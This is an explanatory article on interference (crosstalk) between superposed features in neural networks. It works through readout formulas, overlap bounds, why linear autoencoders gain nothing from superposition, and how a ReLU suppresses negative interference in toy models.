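# Interference between superposed features in neural networks, and how nonlinearities suppress it

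## What is interference between features that share the same dimensions?

Interference in a neural network, sometimes called crosstalk, occurs when one stored feature disturbs the reading of another. It arises when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, because some features must then have overlapping directions.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of m numbers is a vector in an m-dimensional space, and people usually call each coordinate a neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, describe this vector in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a number, usually zero when the property is absent. Examples include a text being in French or a picture containing a floppy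 ear.

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic that trained very small networks on artificial data. The definition of a feature is not fully settled. The paper considers three options: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the third, while acknowledging that it is slightly circular. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter defines the features.

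### Features as directions

The basic assumption is that a layer writes each feature along its own direction. Feature i has a value x_i and a feature direction W_i, which is a vector with m coordinates, and the activation vector h is the sum

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n.

With the n directions as the columns of a matrix W, this is h = Wx. The features may be complicated functions of the input; only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear. The claim that trained networks work like this is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has exceptions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to quantities that vary along curves in activation space and to concepts that take up several dimensions. The theory of interference applies to the features for which the hypothesis holds.

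The overlap of two feature directions W_i and W_j is their inner product W_i·W_j, which is zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles). An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions, because nonzero orthogonal vectors are linearly independent and the space can't contain more than m linearly independent vectors. If a layer with m dimensions represents n > m features, at least one pair of feature directions must overlap.

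Superposition means storing more usable features than there are dimensions. The definition specifies "usable" because even a plane contains any number of distinct directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) splits the idea into two conditions on a set of features. Each feature must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature's value from h, leaving no more than a chosen small fraction of each feature's variance unexplained.

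Two facts make it plausible that a network could meet the second condition. First, the number of almost orthogonal directions in an m-dimensional space, meaning directions whose overlaps are all below some small fixed limit, can grow exponentially with m. Second, most features are sparse, meaning that the activation probability p, the chance that a given feature is nonzero on a given input, is small. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature representing him would rarely be active.

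In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use colour to show how sparsity can make superposed features recoverable. Red, green and blue are represented by three unit vectors 120° apart in a plane. A dark red, with a third of the full amount of red and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink with full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue lands on the same point, because the green and blue together cancel two-thirds of the red. No decoder can tell the two colours apart from that point alone. If no colour may mix all three primaries, which rules out salmon and white, every remaining colour has its own point.

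### The readout formula

A readout is an operation that estimates a feature's value from the activation vector. The simplest takes the inner product of h with the feature's own direction. Substituting the sum for h gives

W_i·h = ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j.

The first term is the signal, which is exactly x_i if W_i has length one. The second term is the interference. Each other feature j adds its own value multiplied by its overlap with i, so j changes the readout of i only if the two directions overlap and j is nonzero on that input. The amount of interference therefore depends on both the network's weights and its data. Interference is positive when it raises the readout and negative when it lowers it. It can occur even when feature i is inactive, and much of the problem is nonzero readouts for absent features.

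Reading each feature with a vector other than its own direction can reduce crosstalk somewhat but cannot eliminate it. Shi and colleagues write the general case with a separate readout vector v_i for each feature i, so the crosstalk from feature j becomes (v_i·W_j)x_j. A perfect readout would require the n-by-n matrix of products v_i·W_j to be the identity, which has rank n, but this matrix has rank at most m for any choice of readout vectors.

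Interference can be helpful as well as harmful. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia text, and found that "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The two words often occur together, so their overlap pushed the readout in the right direction. When features are sparse and nearly independent, as most of the theory assumes, interference acts as noise.

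### Five features in a plane

For example, five features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors spaced 72° apart, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have an overlap of cos 72°, about 0.309, and directions two steps apart have an overlap of cos 144°, about −0.809. If feature 1 has value 1 and the other four are zero, the activation vector is W_1, the direction of feature 1, and the five linear readouts are its inner products with the five directions.

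| Feature | Angle | True value | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 144° | 0 | −0.809 |
| 4 | 216° | 0 | −0.809 |
| 5 | 288° | 0 | 0.309 |

Feature 1 is read out correctly, but the other four readings are wrong, two of them by almost as much as the signal itself. If feature values can never be negative, as in the toy models below, the two readings of −0.809 are recognisable as spurious. The readings of 0.309 are harder to identify as errors, because feature 2 would also give 0.309 if it were weakly active on its own. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes the two negative readings, but removing the positive ones also requires a negative bias.

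Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature absent 90% of the time. The learned directions formed a pentagon.

### Rotated features are not in superposition

Rotating the whole pentagon by any angle changes all the activations but leaves the readouts the same, because rotation preserves inner products. This helps distinguish superposition from a similar-looking phenomenon.

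Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input, can occur without interference between features. Researchers often find such neurons, and superposition is one explanation, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. But a layer with two neurons and only two features can also have polysemantic neurons. If the feature directions are (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), the coordinate axes rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features. The overlap between the directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so when only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readouts are 1 and 0 and there is no interference.

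Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations*, calls rotation a trivial way for a representation to be spread over neurons, since the geometry is unchanged. The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds two other explanations for polysemantic neurons, features that the network does not represent linearly and compositional codes without underlying features. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and co-workers showed that polysemantic neurons can form even in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own, when random initial weights happen to put several features on one neuron and training leaves them there. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of interference. Overlapping directions, together with more recoverable features than dimensions, would be stronger evidence.

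### How much overlap is unavoidable

Some arrangements of n directions are better than others, but there is a floor under all of them. If every direction has length one and n is at least m, the squared overlaps, added up over all ordered pairs of different features, satisfy

Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

The proof uses the n-by-n matrix G = WᵀW, which contains all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. Because W has only m rows, G has rank at most m, so at most m of those eigenvalues are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of m numbers that add up to n total at least n²/m, with equality when the numbers are all equal. Because G is symmetric, the sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so it is also at least n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n, which is n(n −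 m)/m, for the off-diagonal entries.

L. Welch proved a more general version of this result in 1974, according to *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021). Sets of unit vectors that reach the minimum are called unit-norm tight frames, and *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives the theorem with this condition for equality.

For the pentagon, n = 5 and m = 2, so the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction has a squared overlap of about 0.095 with each of its two neighbours and about 0.655 with each of the two more distant directions, which makes 1.5 per feature and 7.5 for all five. The pentagon meets the bound exactly, so no other set of five unit vectors in a plane has less total squared overlap, though some have the same total distributed differently. The 1.5 per feature is more than the feature's squared overlap with itself, which is 1.

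Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap must be at least the square root of that in size, which is the usual form of the Welch bound. The three colour vectors attain this limit, with every overlap equal to −0.5. The pentagon's largest overlap has size 0.81, above its limit of about 0.61.

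In a large layer with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap can be as low as 0.03. One active feature would then shift a typical other readout by only 3% of the active feature's value, but each feature's squared overlaps with the other 9,999 would still add up to 9 on average.

The bound concerns the directions alone. It does not mention how often the features are active, or what happens to the readouts afterwards, and these are the two places where a network can still save something. (Shorter vectors would lower the overlaps too, but they also weaken the signal.)

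### The ReLU autoencoder and its linear twin

To find out when training produces this overlap, Elhage and colleagues built an autoencoder small enough to inspect completely. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow layer. Most later theory uses the same model or a close variant.

The experimenters randomly generate each input as a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. In the basic version, the features are independent and all have the same sparsity. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the web version that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice; an exponential or a power law would have been just as natural.

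The model first compresses the n values into m dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to recover them:

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The weights are tied, so the model compresses the features with the matrix W and recovers them with its transpose, Wᵀ. Each feature is read out along the same direction it was written on, which makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps in the readout formula. The bias b has n learned constants, one for each feature. It lets the model output the average value of a feature it does not represent (0.05 when S is 0.9), and a negative bias can also cancel small amounts of noise.

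Training adjusts W and b to reduce a weighted squared error, summed over inputs and features:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)².

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. It reflects that some features matter more to a real task than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is more useful than most features for classifying dog breeds. One of the first experiments used 20 features and 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so an error on the last feature counted about a thousandth as much as the same error on the first.

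The comparison model has the same data, tied weights and loss but no ReLU, so it computes x' = WᵀWx + b. Any difference in what the two models learn must therefore come from the ReLU. On sparse data, the ReLU model represents more than m features and tolerates some interference between them, while the linear model represents only the m most important features, at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far results from such small models carry over to real networks, but in these models every feature, overlap and error is known.

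## Why does a purely linear network gain nothing from superposition?

A linear network with m hidden dimensions can store more than m features along overlapping directions. But if the features are independent, this never gives a lower error than storing m of them in a dimension each and dropping the rest.

### The linear loss

Take the linear model x' = WᵀWx + b from the previous section, and suppose for now that the n features are independent and equally important, with the same variance σ². Write M for the matrix WᵀW. The error on an input is then

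x − x' = (I − M)x − b.

The bias should make this error zero on average. If μ is the list of feature means, the right choice is b = (I − M)μ, which gives every dropped feature its average value as output. After that, only the variation of the features around their means contributes to the loss. Because the features are independent, the cross terms between them average to zero, and the average loss per input is

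L = σ²‖I − M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The diagonal entries of I − M are 1 − ‖W_i‖² and the others are −W_i·W_j, so the loss splits in two:

L = σ² [ Σ_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² ].

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features at close to full length, an effect that Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second sum is the interference. For five features in two dimensions, four possible arrangements give these values, in units of σ²:

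| Arrangement | First sum | Interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features stored | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Two features with a dimension each | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pentagon, directions of length 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Pentagon, directions of squared length 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

The full-length pentagon does worse than a model that ignores its input and outputs the average of each of the five features. The same happens whenever n is more than 2m. By the overlap bound in the previous section, n unit-length directions have a loss of at least n(n − m)/m, which is then greater than n, the loss from storing nothing.

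### Why m dedicated dimensions are enough

M has rank at most m, so at least n − m of its n eigenvalues are zero. Each eigenvalue λ of M corresponds to an eigenvalue 1 − λ of I − M, which therefore has at least n − m eigenvalues equal to 1. Since I − M is symmetric, its squared entries add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and so

L ≥ (n − m)σ².

A model with m dedicated dimensions already reaches this lower bound, so overlapping the features cannot reduce the loss further. The model stores m features along perpendicular unit vectors and assigns the zero vector to the other n − m. Interference is then zero, and each dropped feature adds σ² to the loss.

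When features differ in importance, the model keeps the most important ones. With importance weights the loss becomes σ²‖D − DM‖², where D is the diagonal matrix with entries √I_i. The matrix DM also has rank at most m, so minimizing the loss means approximating D by a matrix of lower rank. Eckart and Young showed in 1936 that the best rank-m approximation keeps the m largest singular values and discards the rest, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the discarded values. The singular values of D are the √I_i, so the loss is at least σ² times the sum of the n − m smallest importances. Giving a dimension to each of the m most important features achieves this minimum.

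If the m-th and (m + 1)-th importances differ, the best approximation is unique, and any overlap strictly increases the loss. In the earlier experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear model dropped 15 features, which account for about 17% of the total importance. No linear model with 5 dimensions could have left less of the weighted variance unexplained.

### Sparsity changes nothing

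The activation probability p affects the linear loss only through the variance σ². In the toy data, σ² is p/3 − p²/4, which is about 0.083 when the features are always active and 0.031 when they are active 10% of the time. Since σ² multiplies both sums in the loss, the same W minimises the loss at every sparsity level. Elhage and colleagues report the same result for their trained linear models, provided training goes well enough.

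It may seem odd that rare features don't make overlap cheaper. In a linear readout, however, feature j disturbs the reading of feature i whenever j is active, whether or not i is active too. This happens with probability p. The model also gets something out of representing j only when j is active, which again happens with probability p. Making the features rarer reduces the cost and the benefit together. (A ReLU breaks this balance, because it can erase some of the errors that a single active feature causes.)

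When some features are rarer than others, sparsity does affect which ones the model keeps. It keeps the m features with the largest product of importance and variance, so a rare feature has to be correspondingly more important to be kept.

### Overlap is allowed but never pays

The pentagon in the last row of the table reaches the minimum loss of 3, the same as two dedicated dimensions. With equal features, infinitely many solutions tie in this way. The loss equals (n − m)σ² exactly when the m remaining eigenvalues of M are all 1, which makes M an orthogonal projection onto an m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of feature values. Every such subspace gives the same loss. The model has m dedicated dimensions if the subspace lies along m of the feature axes, but if it is tilted, the feature directions are shorter than 1 and at least some of them overlap.

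The tied solutions differ only in how they distribute the error across features. When M is a projection, the readout of feature i recovers a fraction ‖W_i‖² of that feature's variance. These fractions add up to m, because their sum is the trace of a rank-m projection. Dedicating each of the two dimensions to one feature recovers 100% of the variance of two features and none of the other three, while the shrunken pentagon recovers 40% of each feature's variance. Neither solution recovers all five features accurately, so neither would count as superposition under a definition that requires this.

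Overlapping weights in a linear model are therefore poor evidence of superposition. Suppose that the data have their means subtracted and the features are equal. The gradient of the loss is then proportional to (WWᵀ − I)W, so gradient descent only multiplies W from the left, which leaves the subspace spanned by its rows unchanged. A model that starts from random weights ends up with the projection onto a random subspace, and nearly all such subspaces are tilted relative to the feature axes. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar effect in their ReLU model when the features were fully dense. The model represented arbitrary directions because nothing singled out the feature axes. They counted represented features by summing the squared lengths ‖W_i‖², a total that doesn't depend on the tilt.

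### Principal components

This is a special case of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for compressing data. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Projecting onto the first m of these directions loses the least variance. For independent features of unequal variance, the principal components are the feature axes. When the variances are equal, every direction has the same variance, which is why there are ties.

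Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied a linear network with one narrow hidden layer and separate weights for compressing and recovering the input. They proved that if the eigenvalues are distinct, the squared error has a single minimum, up to a change of coordinates in the hidden layer, and there the network projects its input onto the first m principal components. Every other point with zero gradient is a saddle point. At a typical saddle, the network has kept the wrong set of components, and tilting one of them slightly towards an omitted component with more variance lowers the error. So a linear network can't get permanently stuck at a poor local optimum that uses superposition, though it can be slow to leave a bad arrangement. In a companion paper, Baldi notes that saddles with lower error offer fewer directions of escape.

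The change of coordinates had hidden the link with PCA for some time. Baldi and Hornik expected training to pick more or less random hidden coordinates, which would divide the work evenly among the hidden units. They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed principal components.

Extra linear layers don't help either. Multiplying several weight matrices gives a single matrix whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer, so the same floor applies. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of the squared loss of a linear network is a global minimum, whatever the network's depth and width.

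The forces that push the directions apart are visible during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a linear network learning a general mapping from inputs to outputs. They broke the mapping down into independent modes, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern, with a strength s_α. A vector a_α describes how mode α's input pattern connects to the hidden units, and b_α how the hidden units connect to its output pattern. Up to a constant factor, gradient descent then minimises

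Σ_α (s_α − a_α·b_α)² + Σ_{α≠β} (a_α·b_β)².

The first sum makes the two vectors of a mode grow and align until their product matches the mode's strength. The second sum pushes the vectors of different modes towards right angles. If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes, the network keeps only the strongest. Setting a_α = b_α = W_i and all strengths to 1 gives the two sums of the linear loss above. Elhage and colleagues took their account of feature benefit and interference from a similar adaptation.

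The network also learns strong modes first. If a_α and b_α start small, equal, and perpendicular to the vectors of all other modes, their product u follows τ du/dt = 2u(s_α − u), where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. It stays near zero for a while and then rises in an S-shaped curve, over a time roughly proportional to τ/s_α. Saxe and colleagues compared this solution with simulated networks that learned 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. The linear networks started from small random weights, so their modes competed, but the formula still approximated their learning reasonably well. A network with tanh units behaved similarly, though they warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

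### Would a separate readout help?

Untying the weights does not lower the minimum loss of (n − m)σ². If the model has a separate readout vector v_i for each feature, and these are the columns of a matrix V, then VᵀW replaces WᵀW in the loss. VᵀW also has rank at most m, and the squared distance between any such matrix and the identity is at least n − m.

A separate readout does help if the feature directions must have length 1. Shi and colleagues show that for the most evenly spread sets of unit vectors, the unit-norm tight frames, the tied error is n/m times the error of the best separate readout. For the pentagon, a separate readout lowers the loss from 7.5σ² to 3σ². The best readout vectors are the same five directions multiplied by 0.4, so when feature 1 has value 1, the five readings in the previous section's table shrink to 0.4, 0.124, −0.324, −0.324 and 0.124. (These readings omit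 the bias for simplicity.) Scaling down the readout reduces the crosstalk and the signal by the same factor. The tied model can get the same result by shortening its directions, so tying the weights doesn't increase the minimum error when their lengths are free.

An antipodal pair is two features stored in one dimension along opposite directions, so the activation is x_1 − x_2. For two independent features, each equal to 1 with the same probability and 0 otherwise, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. A ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it when they are sparse. Linear probes are linear readouts that researchers fit to a network's activations to test whether it represents some property, so a low probe score need not mean that the feature is absent, as Shi and colleagues point out.

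### Small errors, large loss

The argument so far depends on measuring success by total squared error. Suppose a layer stores 10,000 features along unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and each feature is active on one input in a thousand. About ten features are active at a time. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the interference in each readout has a standard deviation of about 0.055. An active feature has an average value of 0.5, so most active features would stand out clearly.

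This readout nevertheless has a very large squared error. The feature is almost always zero, so a constant guess is almost always nearly right, while the readout's interference has nine times the feature's variance. Multiplying the readouts by 0.1 would reduce the loss to the linear optimum, which still leaves 90% of the variance unexplained.

The theorem is compatible with a result that uses a different criterion. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Garg and co-workers that one linear map can read a number of features exponential in m, each to within a fixed tolerance, as long as only a few are active at once. These approximate readings contain the information about which features are active, but deciding that a reading of 0.05 means "absent" and a reading of 0.5 means "present" takes a threshold, which a linear network doesn't have.

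### When the features are correlated

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the features are independent. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the minimum loss with equal importances is the sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues of Σ. This sum is (n − m)σ² for independent features of equal variance σ², but it can be much smaller for correlated features, and it is zero if Σ has rank at most m.

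The simplest case is a pair of features that always have the same value, x_1 = x_2 = x, in a layer with one dimension. The layer can store both along the same direction, with W_1 = W_2 = 1/√2. The activation is then √2·x, and each readout gives x exactly. Half of each readout is signal from the feature itself, and half is interference from the other feature. If the tied model used the dimension for feature 1 alone, it would lose all the variance of feature 2.

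Weaker correlation gives a smaller advantage. If the two features have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ ≥ 0, the shared direction has a total loss of (1 − ρ)σ², against σ² for a dedicated dimension. The two losses are equal at ρ = 0, as before, and recovery from the shared direction is perfect at ρ = 1. Elhage and colleagues studied pairs that are always active together but whose values are otherwise unrelated, for which ρ is about 0.73 when p is 0.1. When their model had too little room for both features, it stored their sum and dropped their difference. It could then no longer tell the two apart, although by this formula the sum alone recovers about 86% of each feature's variance.

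Prieto and colleagues treat the general case. When Σ has rank at most m, the optimal linear autoencoder is a projection that reproduces every input exactly, apart from the means, which the bias handles. Feature i itself contributes ‖W_i‖²x_i to readout i, so the interference must equal the remainder, (1 − ‖W_i‖²)x_i, which is always proportional to the signal. They call a feature linearly superposed if it belongs to a set of features in superposition and a linear decoder can recover it accurately. Whether this should count as superposition is partly a matter of taste. The layer represents more than m named features, but those features contain at most m independent quantities, so the layer stores no more than m.

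In their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions on word lists from Wikipedia. The lists covered the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. The names of the months follow a cyclic pattern in these data. January, for example, appears more often with December and February than with August. When projected onto their two main components, the learned directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, as the months did in PCA of the raw data. A linear decoder trained to recover the months explained 98% of their variance, even though no two month directions were orthogonal.

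That result shows both overlap and linear recovery, which is what their definition requires. It doesn't quite show that the overlap helped, since with only twelve directions in a space of 1,000, a separately trained decoder can undo the overlaps. Comparing how well the network reconstructs a word on its own and in context gives better evidence. Given "Christmas" as the only word in the input, the network returned about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation passages that contained the word, interference from the other words brought the output closer to 1. The percentage was the same for "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct at all without the words that usually appear with it. Because this help depends on correlations in the training data, the network reconstructs a word only weakly in an unusual context.

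Narrow layers and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, both favour this solution. The squared lengths of the feature directions add up to m in a projection of rank m, but to about n in a network that stores all n features at full length and filters out the interference. In the Wikipedia models, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

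In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that 4,073 of the 10,000 words could still be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder, while 522, the most frequent ones, were in linear superposition. They set the threshold for recovery at 50% of the variance.

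## How does the loss split into feature benefit and interference once a ReLU is added?

Adding a ReLU to the output removes part of the interference that prevents superposition in a linear model. On sparse inputs, the loss still splits into feature benefit and interference, but the interference term now includes only the overlaps that push an absent feature's readout above zero.

Elhage and colleagues derive this split for independent features that are each active with probability p. They group the inputs by how many features are active, an idea they credit to their coauthor Jared Kaplan.

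### Grouping inputs by the number of active features

A particular set of k features is active, with the other n − k absent, with probability p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). Let L_k be the average loss when exactly those features are active, summed over all sets of k features. The average loss per input is then

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n.

Each step to the right adds another factor of about p, so the terms with k = 0 and k = 1 dominate as p falls. There are many more sets of two features than single features, however, so p has to be small compared with 1/n. With 20 features, inputs divide up as follows:

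| p | No active features | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 2% | 0.02% |

With 80 features and p = 0.01, 19% of inputs have two or more active features.

### Blank inputs

When every feature is zero, so is the activation vector, and the output for feature i is ReLU(b_i). The correct output is zero, so

L_0 = Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)².

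This term penalises only positive biases. In a linear model, it would penalise negative ones too, because the model would output a negative number where the correct output is zero.

A small positive bias still lowers the loss overall for a feature that the model doesn't represent, because it sets the output to the feature's average value, p/2. This average approaches zero as the feature becomes rarer.

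### One active feature

Suppose that only feature i is active, with value x_i. The activation vector is x_i W_i. The model outputs ReLU(‖W_i‖²x_i + b_i) for feature i, where the correct answer is x_i, and ReLU((W_j·W_i)x_i + b_j) for every other feature j, where the correct answer is zero. Squaring these errors, weighting them by importance and averaging over x_i gives

L_1 = Σ_i ∫₀¹ I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖²x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ I_j ReLU((W_j·W_i)x_i + b_j)² dx_i.

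The structure is easier to see at x_i = 1, where the integrals disappear:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)².

The first sum is the feature benefit part and the second is the interference. Without the ReLUs and biases, this would be the linear loss of the previous section with importance weights:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)².

The ReLU hardly changes the feature benefit part of the loss. It has no effect on this part when ‖W_i‖² + b_i is positive, and otherwise it reduces the error by replacing a negative output with zero. In the interference part, the ReLU removes every term where W_j·W_i + b_j is zero or less. With zero biases, this removes all the negative overlaps. A negative bias b_j also removes positive overlaps smaller than |b_j|.

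The loss weights interference from feature i on feature j by I_j, the importance of the feature where the error occurs. If features also differ in how often they occur, the weight also depends on the frequency of feature i, which causes the error. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives the loss for this case, with equal importances and exactly one active feature per input, and multiplies each term by the activation probability of feature i.

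### Five features in a plane again

The ReLU can reverse the ranking of feature arrangements. The table below applies the formulas at x_i = 1 to five equally important features in two dimensions, with all biases zero.

| Arrangement | Linear total | Benefit part | Interference with ReLU | ReLU total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features stored | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Two features with a dimension each | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
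| Two antipodal pairs, one feature dropped | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pentagon, directions of length 1 | 7.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pentagon, directions of squared length 0.4 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 1.95 |

The full-length pentagon is the worst of these arrangements for the linear model and the best for the ReLU model. Most of its interference in the linear model came from directions 144° apart. Their overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes that interference and leaves only the interference between neighbours. Shrinking the directions helped in the linear model, but with the ReLU it reduces feature benefit more than it reduces interference.

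With a ReLU, the balance between feature benefit and interference also depends on how rarely features are active. In an antipodal pair, a single active feature no longer causes any error. Shi and colleagues point out that the remaining errors require both features to be active, which happens with probability p², whereas the benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p.

With zero biases, every output is proportional to x_i, so averaging over the feature's possible values divides all these totals by three. With nonzero biases, each average has to be calculated separately. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) did this for equally important features in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* and obtained a closed formula for the loss when one feature is active. For example, a positive overlap g and a negative bias b contribute (g + b)³/(3g) if g + b is positive.

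They also proved that, in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss, where its gradient is zero. With six features and exactly one active at a time, a pentagon that drops the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069, and a hexagon has a loss of 0.048. The missing feature accounts for 0.056 of the pentagon's loss, or about four-fifths. The remaining 0.013 corresponds to a total of about 0.24 in the table's units, compared with 0.95 without biases. It is lower because the optimal pentagon has negative biases and longer directions.

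The general minimum is harder to find. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports no solution for the optimal weights and biases, even with one active feature per input. It describes them only qualitatively: squared lengths close to 1, overlaps as small as possible, and slightly negative biases of about the same size as the overlaps.

### The Thomson problem

In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson asked how electrons confined to the surface of a sphere would arrange themselves to minimise their electrical energy. Two electrons settle at opposite points, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

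Elhage and colleagues noticed that the one-active-feature loss becomes a similar problem under three assumptions. All features must be equally important, a fixed number of them must have directions of length 1 while the rest have length zero, and all biases must be zero. The benefit part is then a constant, the number of dropped features. The only thing left to minimise is

Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i·W_j)²,

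which depends on how the unit vectors are spread over a sphere in m dimensions.

The energy function differs from Thomson's, though. Two electrons at distance r have an energy proportional to 1/r, so they repel each other at every distance. Two unit vectors at distance r have an inner product of 1 − r²/2, which is negative once r exceeds √2, the distance between perpendicular directions. Feature directions therefore "repel" each other only when they are less than 90° apart.

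This leaves many ties that Thomson's energy would break. An m-dimensional space has room for up to 2m directions with no two closer than 90°, and any such arrangement has zero energy. For instance, three features in a plane can form an equilateral triangle, or an antipodal pair with the third feature at right angles to it. Both arrangements store the features without error when only one is active.

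The comparison still helped interpret trained models. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms, often in separate groups at right angles. Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem for a small number of electrons. The five-electron solution, a triangular bipyramid, appeared as a triangle and an antipodal pair in perpendicular subspaces.

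Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model. Shi and colleagues describe a result that gives this some support. In a related model with a quadratic objective, Scherlis and co-workers found that the features tend to form one large block instead of small polytopes. The assumptions behind the comparison also hold only roughly in the ReLU model. Trained pentagons, for example, do not lie on the unit circle, because the model learns slightly negative biases and adjusts the lengths to compensate.

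### What the trained models learn

In their experiment with 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances of 0.7^i, Elhage and colleagues plotted the length ‖W_i‖ for each feature, which is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. They also measured how much the feature shares its direction with others, using

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i·W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. This is zero when no other feature direction overlaps W_i. A value of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate this direction as strongly as feature i itself.

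The linear model kept the five most important features at every sparsity level, as expected, and the ReLU model did the same when all features were always active.

As the features became sparser, the ReLU model began to represent more than five. The less important features started to share dimensions first, while the most important ones kept their own, probably because the loss gives large weights to interference in an important feature's readout, so disturbing that readout increases the loss more. The early arrangements were antipodal pairs, which have only negative overlaps. At high sparsity, all the represented features were in superposition, the model continued to add more, and positive overlaps and negative biases appeared.

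A smaller model with five features of varying importance in two dimensions went through the same stages. With dense features, it stored the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored the four most important as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In the table above, which assumes equal importance, the ReLU totals for these three arrangements are 3, 1 and 0.95.

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 80 features and 20 dimensions. They changed the importances from 0.7^i to 0.9^i because the last features would otherwise have had almost no weight. A linear model with 20 dimensions leaves about 12% of the total importance unrepresented, compared with 17% in the smaller setup. The ReLU models followed essentially the same pattern as before.

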